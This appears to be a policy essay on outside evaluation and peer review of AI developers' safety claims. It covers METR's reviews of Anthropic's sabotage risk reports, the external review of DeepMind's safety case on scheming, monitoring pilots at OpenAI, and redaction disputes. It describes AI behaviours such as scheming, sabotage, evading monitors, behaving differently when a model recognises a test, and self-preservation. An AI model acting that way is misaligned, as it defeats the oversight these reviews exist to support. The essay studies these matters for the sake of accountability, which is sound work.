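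METR had obtained better terms from OpenAI before. After its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato publicly listed what was missing, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. OpenAI therefore let METR tell readers about redactions in an investigation that had embarrassed the company, while the monitoring pilot that same summer gave METR and Redwood no right to disclose redactions.

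The pilot's different purpose may explain this. METR and Redwood said they had not intended it to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. OpenAI was the main reader, and it received the whole report and could fix the faults. That is a good use of an outside evaluator, but it gives the public little basis for judging whether the monitoring is adequate now.

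Terms also varied among the four November agreements, which thezvi, a blogger who follows AI, described in detail. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It will have copies of the model from different stages of the run, records of what the model did, and the alarms that monitoring raised. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader, general survey of misbehaviour across the company. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second METR assessment, of monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

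Transluce has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour are good enough and broad enough, and a follow-up of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns along the way. This work may be useful, but it resembles a technical service more than an inspection.

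The restriction on Transluce covers the models the public knows least about. This matters because in METR's work at Anthropic, the unreleased models were what showed how fast the company was progressing.

### What the redactions at Anthropic hid

METR concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It relied partly on a combined benchmark index that Anthropic calculates for its models. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

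METR thought the company's use of AI in its research probably accounted for most of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not. It saw no sign of a serious bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months.

Readers can't check these conclusions equally well, because the redactions hid more of the evidence for some than for others. The public version includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, so outsiders can at least examine the trend in them. But Anthropic produced the scores, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data and doing analysis for the project. METR was less independent in obtaining the figures than in drawing conclusions from them.

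The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up is harder to check. The public evidence includes interviews and informal polls in which Anthropic staff who used its strongest internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR finds such reports hard to interpret, which seems right. If everyone had become 12 times as productive at the work that limits progress, progress would probably have sped up by more than a factor of two. Staff may overrate their own gains, or AI may speed up work that was not limiting progress. NDTV reported that the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

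Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have almost nothing to examine on the part of the report that bears most directly on what happens next. If a shortage of computing power or data is about to slow Anthropic down, the doubling may be temporary, but if nothing is in the way, progress could get even faster. METR was also least sure of this part. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it might have missed important ones. Another specialist might well have reached a different view from the same evidence.

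Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving a summary. Readers can learn, for example, that METR had "training compute metrics in many relevant domains", but not which measurements it had or lacked.

METR's right to say where its findings relied on hidden evidence was still valuable, because it let readers separate what they could examine from what they had to take on METR's word. METR's reputation makes it reasonable to accept some of what they could not examine, even though one team member had job talks with Anthropic.

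### The September promises

While METR was still working on its assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and committed the company to independent embedded evaluators with the same level of access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to match that commitment. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, has said that METR's assessment began well before the pledge and was separate from it, ETV Bharat reported. The assessment therefore can't count as fulfilling the pledge. Anthropic will have to show that it is keeping its commitment through later engagements, beginning with Accenture's.

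On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the conditions that embedded evaluators need. Besides the rules on ownership and payment, the letter calls for:

- access equal to that of the senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data;
- candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff;
- prompt and unfiltered communication with the company's board;
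- publication of findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions that protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety;
- protection from lawsuits and loss of funding when findings are unflattering.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

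That claim is plausible. The four evaluators are credible, and at least three of them will assess something that could reasonably be called a safety control or a test of one. But Altman pledged more than that. NPR quoted him as promising "employee-like access", which is vague because few employees of any large company can see everything. A salesperson at OpenAI presumably can't read the training data. The letter's comparison with senior staff who do similar work is much more useful, because one can check whether an evaluator sees what OpenAI's own head of risk assessment sees.

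OpenAI's agreements fall short of that. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and none of the four evaluators has access to the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. This fits OpenAI's description, which lists access to researchers for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR. However, OpenAI did choose several organisations with different specialities, as the letter recommends, and Apollo's redaction terms are closer to the letter's recommendations than those of the year's other arrangements. OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how much the redactions weaken its case.

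METR's terms at Anthropic were in some ways the reverse, with deep access but no limit on what Anthropic could redact. The letter would allow redactions only on particular grounds and for a limited time. It might not have prevented many of them, since Anthropic could have cited intellectual property or public safety for most of what it removed. The letter also names nobody to settle disputes over whether a redaction meets those grounds. The time limit would have made more difference, because secrets about how to train a model lose their value within a few years, and other researchers could then have checked METR's reasoning.

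### Why developers want secrecy

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. His reasons for them were that the evidence was commercially sensitive, and that an exact account of what was speeding up Anthropic's research might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing.

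The second reason is serious, and unusual in that a critic of the AI industry might share it. It is also convenient, since it would justify hiding the information that a competitor would pay for. An outsider can't tell how much of the redacted text would have helped a rival. One way round this would be to show the full report to people who don't work for a competitor. The blogger thezvi, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, urged Congress to subpoena the report.

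The case for secrecy is stronger for monitoring systems. A list of ways to evade a monitor would help an attacker, and future AI models might learn from it if it ended up in their training data. It makes sense to withhold such details, at least until the developer has fixed the faults and somebody has checked the fixes. But that doesn't explain why METR and Redwood could not say that OpenAI had removed something from their summary, since saying so wouldn't reveal how to evade a monitor.

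AI companies also fear that evaluators working inside the company could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA. This could happen unintentionally. Someone who has seen how one company trains its models may find it hard not to draw on that knowledge while advising another, and the few organisations that do this work tend to partner with several developers. Charnock and colleagues add that even grey-box access can expose trade secrets, because researchers have used a model's word probabilities to work out details of its design.

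Hackers may also attack an evaluator to reach the developers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later methodically probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. This risk gives developers some reason to insist that evaluators work on the developer's computers and leave them on its premises, as OpenAI did in the summer.

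Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with methods other industries already use. An evaluator might work in a supervised reading room, using an account that expires automatically and a log that records every file opened. Software could let evaluators test a model's internals without being able to copy the model. However, some of the tools that best protect privacy are slow on large computations, and one kind needs every party to be online at once. All of these measures take up the time of staff who may have no experience of hosting inspectors, though appointing one person to deal with evaluators would help.

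These precautions control where evaluators see secrets and what they can take with them. They address most of the objections to deep access, but they don't settle who should decide what the public gets to read, because a developer would still want a say in the report even if its secrets were perfectly secure.

### The critics of OpenAI's agreements and the October dismissals

OpenAI's critics mostly welcomed the November agreements as a first step but objected that OpenAI chose the questions. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom thezvi quotes, called METR's part extremely narrow. Thezvi thinks the agreements leave out the most important job, checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments. An evaluator may examine one training run very well and never learn that the company skipped a required test on another.

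OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the evaluators would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also said the evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Apollo may publish information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cancelled a test after a bad first result. If Apollo finds no record of the test and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI and Apollo's readers from gossip and honest mistakes,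 but it can also stop Apollo from reporting misconduct that leaves no written record, because an employee's word may be the only evidence.

Outside investigations also depend on employees being willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that carried out the investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

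The three researchers have instead emphasized what they see as OpenAI's retreat from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were having such conversations at all, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

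These accounts don't directly contradict each other. The three researchers may have broken a rule about sharing information, and the rule may also have been stricter than Altman's pledge implied. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared, with whom, and what permission they thought they had, and none of that is public.

Whatever the truth, OpenAI's remaining staff know that three colleagues who worked with outside evaluators lost their jobs over information sharing. An employee with doubts about a safety test now has a reason to say less when an evaluator asks about it, even in an approved interview. The open letter calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation but doesn't call for the same protection for employees who talk to them.

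## How evaluations are peer reviewed now

An evaluator with deep access to a company can still choose a weak test, or conclude too much from a sound one. Peer review should catch such mistakes, but reviewers of AI evaluations differ widely in their access and authority. Some can reject a paper but have no access to the company, while others read confidential drafts but need the developer's permission to publish their opinions.

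### Three purposes of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. Suppose a developer reports that its model could not help a novice make a biological weapon. An outsider might try to confirm the developer's work by running the same test again (which the Forum calls replication testing), asking whether the questions cover what a novice would need (methodology review), or following the reasoning from the scores to the conclusion (holistic review). The outsider might also test the claim by a different method (robustness). Or a developer that employs no virologists might ask the outsider to supply some (supplementation).

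Only confirmation is peer review in the usual sense. A test by another method produces new evidence, which someone should also review. An outsider who adds missing expertise becomes one of the test's authors. A virologist who wrote the questions, for example, is badly placed to judge whether they were the right ones.

The Forum acknowledges that each kind of confirmation has limits. Replication is expensive and needs a near-identical model and an exact record of the procedure, which are often hard to get. Methodology review works best while the developer can still change the test, but it can't catch a bug that appears only when the test runs. A holistic review can expose an argument that treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, but it relies on documents, which describe how safeguards should work and not necessarily how they do.

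The Forum presents all this as a description of what its members do or have considered, not as a rule.

### Conference review of benchmarks

Most academic benchmarks are peer reviewed through conferences. The authors submit a paper, several volunteers from the same field read and score it, the authors reply, and a more senior volunteer recommends acceptance or rejection. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. By 2026 it had become a track for evaluations and datasets, where a paper on how to test models can qualify without offering a new benchmark.

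Reviewers see the paper and usually the data and code. In 2025 the track's organisers began requiring authors to make datasets available to reviewers at submission, with a description in a standard machine-readable format. Reviewers can ask for clearer definitions, further experiments or error bars, and can recommend rejection if they don't get them, which gives them more power than most other reviewers of AI evaluations have.

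Conference reviewers lack the time to check a benchmark's tasks thoroughly. SWE-bench passed review at ICLR, a leading conference, in 2024. OpenAI later checked the benchmark's tasks using more than 5,000 separate ratings by programmers, which no volunteer reviewer with several other papers to read could have supplied. Reviewers also let through faults that are visible in the paper itself. For example, Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark papers lack statistical comparisons.

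Acceptance also depends heavily on who happens to review the paper. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on

2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%

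of them, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23% of them, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). If both committees accept the same number of papers, the papers that each accepts and the other rejects make up about 11.5% of submissions. For a committee that accepts a quarter of submissions, that is nearly half of the papers it accepts. The organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again.

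In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) re-examined their data from NeurIPS 2014. Reviewers' scores had no relation to later citation counts among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

Both experiments covered ordinary research papers, so the figures for benchmark papers could be better or worse. A benchmark gives reviewers more to check, but they may disagree about whether it measures anything worthwhile. If the pattern holds for benchmarks too, acceptance is modest evidence that a benchmark has no glaring fault, but readers can infer little about its quality from a rejection.

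### Reviewing a system card like a journal article

Developers seldom submit their system cards to a conference or journal. Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues (2024) nevertheless reviewed OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published with a system card in March 2023, as if it were a submitted manuscript. Their review, *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card*, appeared in PLOS Digital Health in January 2024. The team included specialists in AI, public health, law, social science and bioethics, and they judged the report by established guidelines for peer review.

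The reviewers welcomed the system card as a serious attempt to describe risks and what OpenAI had done about them. They also raised the kinds of complaints found in ordinary peer review. OpenAI had disclosed too little about the training data for anyone to judge what biases the model might have absorbed. The report lacked estimates of confidence and uncertainty, which matter a great deal if a hospital uses the model, and it did not properly address privacy or intellectual property.

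A journal editor would have held the article until the authors replied to these comments, but OpenAI had no obligation to reply, and its product had already been on sale for ten months. The reviewers had only the public document, so they could point out missing information about the training data but could not judge the data's quality. Though now mainly of historical interest, the review showed that ordinary referees without special access could find important gaps in a developer's report. The uncertainty estimates they found missing are now part of STREAM, the reporting template for chemical and biological tests.

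### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had much more information for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which argue from test results and other evidence that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic has sent METR some of these reports since 2025. METR sees passages that Anthropic removes from the public version and can put questions to the company. It judges each main claim separately, asking whether Anthropic supplied enough information, whether the reasoning holds, and whether METR agrees. It then grades its objections as minor, significant (they cast doubt on a claim but don't change the overall conclusion) or critical.

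In its first sabotage risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes giving Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic openly called for volunteers, but METR completed only one interview before finishing its review. METR noticed no substantial inconsistency, which is mildly reassuring.

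METR achieved more with a follow-up question. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because the report used that reasoning as evidence of what the model was trying to do, and the evidence is weaker if the model has learned to write reasoning that looks acceptable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone with only the published document could hardly have discovered this, and Anthropic had apparently not known it either.

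Over two months of exchanges, METR's list shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of the issues on the final list were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more issues than the drop in the totals shows.

The second report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised two major objections. The first was that Anthropic had tested the model's behaviour largely in artificial scenarios, without thoroughly analysing whether the model recognised them as tests and behaved differently as a result. The second was that Anthropic's report contained little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own, and relied on a survey of 16 employees.

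Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR withdrew two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues was that METR wanted Anthropic to say, in testable terms, which abilities a model would need to cause the harm in question. The other was METR's objection that the argument considered only one stage of training as a source of dangerous goals. Several minor issues concerned reasoning that Anthropic had not spelled out. But both major objections remained, so the revision seems to have improved the argument more than the evidence.

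METR also dropped or softened some objections because of Anthropic's private answers. For example, Anthropic disclosed that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments. Both reactions are reasonable, and no one who read only the public report would have had the second.

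METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the staff survey as too coarse. Anthropic had asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would therefore have been the same whether all 16 put the chance at 45% or at 1%.

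Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Three thought such a replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly said so. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so any changes of mind were likely to be toward lower risk. The wording of the survey could have pushed answers in the same direction, since one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

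METR recommended more neutral wording, more respondents and an option for chances below 1%. It also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. AI progress could still speed up dramatically if models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

In both 2026 reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks or months without serious trouble. Anthropic could not have known this when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement supports the conclusion but not Anthropic's argument for it.

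METR published two versions of each 2026 review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that accounted for Anthropic's changes. For the section on automated research, the second version anticipated corrections that Anthropic had not yet published, and METR advised readers to use the first. Journals often keep referees' comments private. If METR had done the same, readers would have seen a corrected report with a mild review and would not have learned what the review had changed.

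Anthropic kept a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR could say throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic redacted nothing from the 2025 review or the 2026 review on automated research. In the other 2026 review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

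Anthropic also asks reviewers to judge its redactions. METR thought the five in the Opus 4.6 report were defensible overall, though it would have labelled one differently and thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in another with little downside. Anthropic has since said in its risk document on Claude Mythos Preview that it will ask all of that document's internal and external reviewers to comment on its redactions.

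METR still cannot check much of what it is told. For instance, it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of growth in the effective computing power behind its models. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

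Reviewers can also miss problems outside their assignment. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off from May 2025 to April 2026 on its platforms for collecting human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access. METR was reviewing Anthropic's reports for much of that time, but on other risks, and it stated that it had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. To find the gap, someone would have had to compare what the filters were supposed to cover with the traffic they checked.

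### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most capable people and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
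2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a critic has to show that a premise is false or poorly supported, or that its terms are too vague to judge whether it is true.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed a DeepMind safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). Six people with backgrounds in system safety, AI governance and machine learning each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Some of them had not worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from published documents.

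The six reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop. After studying the method, each member read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would simply adopt a colleague's view. The team then examined what the case covered and what decision it was for. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for a weakness at every step, and criticised each other's findings. Others drew up their own account of how the model could cause harm, to compare with DeepMind's. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case was not good enough to justify deployment.

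Many of their objections concerned scope. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run services such as Search and Gmail. It did not make clear whether "the model" included the tools and memory that staff might connect to it. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

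The reviewers also disputed the first premise. DeepMind had supported it partly by claiming that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and may have cost Britain alone $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

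CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind's main claim covered honest mistakes, although DeepMind could reply that a safety case about scheming doesn't have to. The claim said that the model could not cause severe harm at all, without mentioning scheming, and the reviewers understood that DeepMind meant it to be that broad.

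DeepMind had labelled its support for the claim about workplace oversight "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither formal threat modelling nor worked examples, only a short paragraph comparing AI with human employees. They thought the comparison was weak, because AI systems work faster and in greater numbers, and can produce more than people have time to check. Outside readers seem to me best at finding this sort of fault, since they need no secret information to notice that a citation or label overstates what the text contains.

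For the second premise, the team asked how much DeepMind's test results should change a reader's mind. Evidence supports a claim more strongly the more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model without the dangerous ability would fail the tests 95% of the time, while a model with it would still fail 60% of the time because the tests are narrow. Failure is then only about 1.6 times as likely for the model without the ability, and a reader who began at even odds should become about 61% confident that the ability is absent. The reviewers did not publish such numbers because they considered them too subjective and because the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

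The three counter-cases criticised DeepMind for relying on these tests and on human oversight, and for testing the product without examining the organisation around it. Aviation and nuclear regulators, for example, also want evidence about how a company works. DeepMind had listed some weaknesses in its case and still expected the case to hold for the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

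The main text of the review mentions no reply from DeepMind and no change to the safety case. It praises DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for releasing its tests, without which the review would have been impossible.

Some of the criticism deserves less weight. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias. They applied the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had made one on this basis. Certain complaints, such as the one about resting an argument on an "or", are about breaking the rules of the reviewers' chosen framework, which doesn't make the logic invalid. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had skipped a missing analysis or just not published it.

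Better contact with DeepMind would have settled that last question quickly. The reviewers had most of their doubts, at least in outline, after the first reading, and they spent much of their effort reconstructing information that DeepMind might have been able to provide. With a closer working relationship, the reviewers say, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. But they needed nobody's permission to publish, whereas METR got answers and corrections from Anthropic under an agreement that let Anthropic block the review.

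### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Rival developers have expertise that most outside reviewers lack. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published their findings on 27 August. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models in order to test the models themselves.

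In the Forum's terms, this was a test by another method, and neither company reviewed the other's reasoning about risk. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that Anthropic looked for behaviours including flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help people do harm. They found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as Anthropic's own models. VentureBeat reported that both companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than reasoning models.

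Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 is more believable because it came from a competitor with no commercial reason to flatter the model. Competitors may still test each other leniently if each expects to be tested in return, or if public alarm about AI would hurt both. Each company chose its own tests and published its own account, so an outsider has little chance of detecting such leniency.

The results also depended on what each company valued. In one set of OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and were wrong more often. A hospital might prefer a model that declines more often, while a novelist might prefer one that answers more. Each company also knew its own models better than the other's, so comparing the scores directly is unreliable.

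The exercise covered only models already on the market, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the findings came out. Anthropic hoped the exercise would help "establish production-ready best practices", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. A regular exchange on unreleased models would be more useful for developing such practices, but each company would have to show a rival its unreleased products.

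Of the reviewers in the table below, only conference reviewers have the power to block anything, and that power is limited to rejecting papers. The other reviews concerned models already in use, and the reviewers could not require the developer to withdraw or retest those models.

| Form of review | Purpose in the Forum's scheme | What reviewers see | What they can demand | What they tend to miss |
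|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference review of benchmarks | Confirmation | The paper, and usually the data and code | Changes, on pain of rejection | Faults in individual tasks |
| Journal-style review of GPT-4's report | Confirmation | The public report | Nothing | Training data and unpublished results |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Confirmation, with some of METR's own test results | Unredacted drafts, some internal material and answers to questions | Nothing, but Anthropic has answered questions and made corrections | Risks outside the assignment, and safeguards that don't run as described |
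| Review of DeepMind's safety case | Confirmation | The public safety case and related documents | Nothing | Analysis that exists only inside the company |
| OpenAI and Anthropic exchange | Robustness | The other company's public models, with some safeguards relaxed | Only what the two companies agree | Unreleased models and internal decisions |

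## Ways to organise peer review of evaluations

METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey only after employees had filled it in, when it was too late to change the questions. Whoever organises peer review has to decide when it happens, who picks the reviewers, what the reviewers may see, whether anyone has to respond to them, and what to do when the two sides can't agree. Other fields have tried several solutions, and some have measured the results.

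### Reviewing the plan before there are results

Psychology journals have done the most to move review earlier. In a registered report, researchers send the journal their question and proposed method before they run the study. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes two stages. Reviewers first judge whether the question matters and whether the method could answer it. If they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the results, whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow their plan. Once the results are in, reviewers check only that the researchers kept to the plan and interpreted their findings responsibly. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, researchers can make only minor changes after the first stage, with the editor's approval, but they may add unplanned analyses.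 The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

Using registered reports seems to strongly affect which results get published. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. This may be partly because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt.

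That explanation works less well for parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers, found that 28.4% of statistical tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4% in registered reports. If these abilities don't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. The rate in registered reports is consistent with that (95% range 4.0% to 16.8%), but the rate in ordinary papers is far higher.

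Registered reports may also be better research. The Center for Open Science describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 similar papers. The registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria, much higher for the rigour of their methods and slightly higher for novelty. The format was not assigned at random, so more careful researchers may have chosen it, although half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports.

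Developers usually hope that a safety test will find no problems. Promising before the test to publish the results would stop them from releasing only the reassuring reports, as the developer in the invented coding-agent example did.

Early reviewers can also catch faults in how a group plans to select its tasks, before anyone has written a question. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed. Those five models were bound to score badly, so any new model would look better by comparison even if it was no more capable.

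NeurIPS tried the format for machine learning in a 2020 workshop, *The pre-registration experiment*, which invited papers that described an experiment without results, so that reviewers would have to judge the design instead of comparing scores. The following year, NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* ran a full cycle of such reviews. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that finding qualified reviewers is the main practical obstacle. Pre-registration without review is easier, because researchers only need someone to put a date on their plan. Readers can then see whether the group changed its method after seeing the results, but no reviewer will have improved the plan before the experiment. The Evaluation Cards template by Reuel and colleagues includes a question about whether a test's builders pre-registered their plan.

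Red teaming doesn't fit either format well, because specialists have to follow up on whatever they find. A plan can still specify how many people will attack the model, for how long, and what counts as a successful attack.

### Running the code

Reviewers of a plan can't tell whether the finished software works. Since 2011, some computer science conferences have had a separate committee, often made up of doctoral students, to check this in a process called artifact evaluation. After a conference accepts a paper, its authors can submit their code and data. Committee members install the software, run it and compare the output with the paper. Papers that pass get a badge, and those that fail normally stay in the conference. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in the field, gives separate badges for code that is available, code that works, and results that other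 people have reproduced.

There is less evidence about the effect of these badges than about the effect of registered reports. Submission is usually voluntary, and authors who know their code works are more likely to apply, so comparing papers with and without badges doesn't show much about their effect. But the process suits AI benchmarks well. A student could have exposed τ-bench's marking fault in an afternoon by running an agent that does nothing. The committee doesn't replace reviewers who know the subject, because a poorly chosen benchmark can still run perfectly and get a badge.

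### How many reviewers, and from where

Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of n reviewers notices it is

1 − 0.6ⁿ

which is 78% for three reviewers and 95% for six. The 40% is an invented figure, and may be optimistic. When the *British Medical Journal* planted nine serious errors in a paper, reviewers found fewer than three of them on average.

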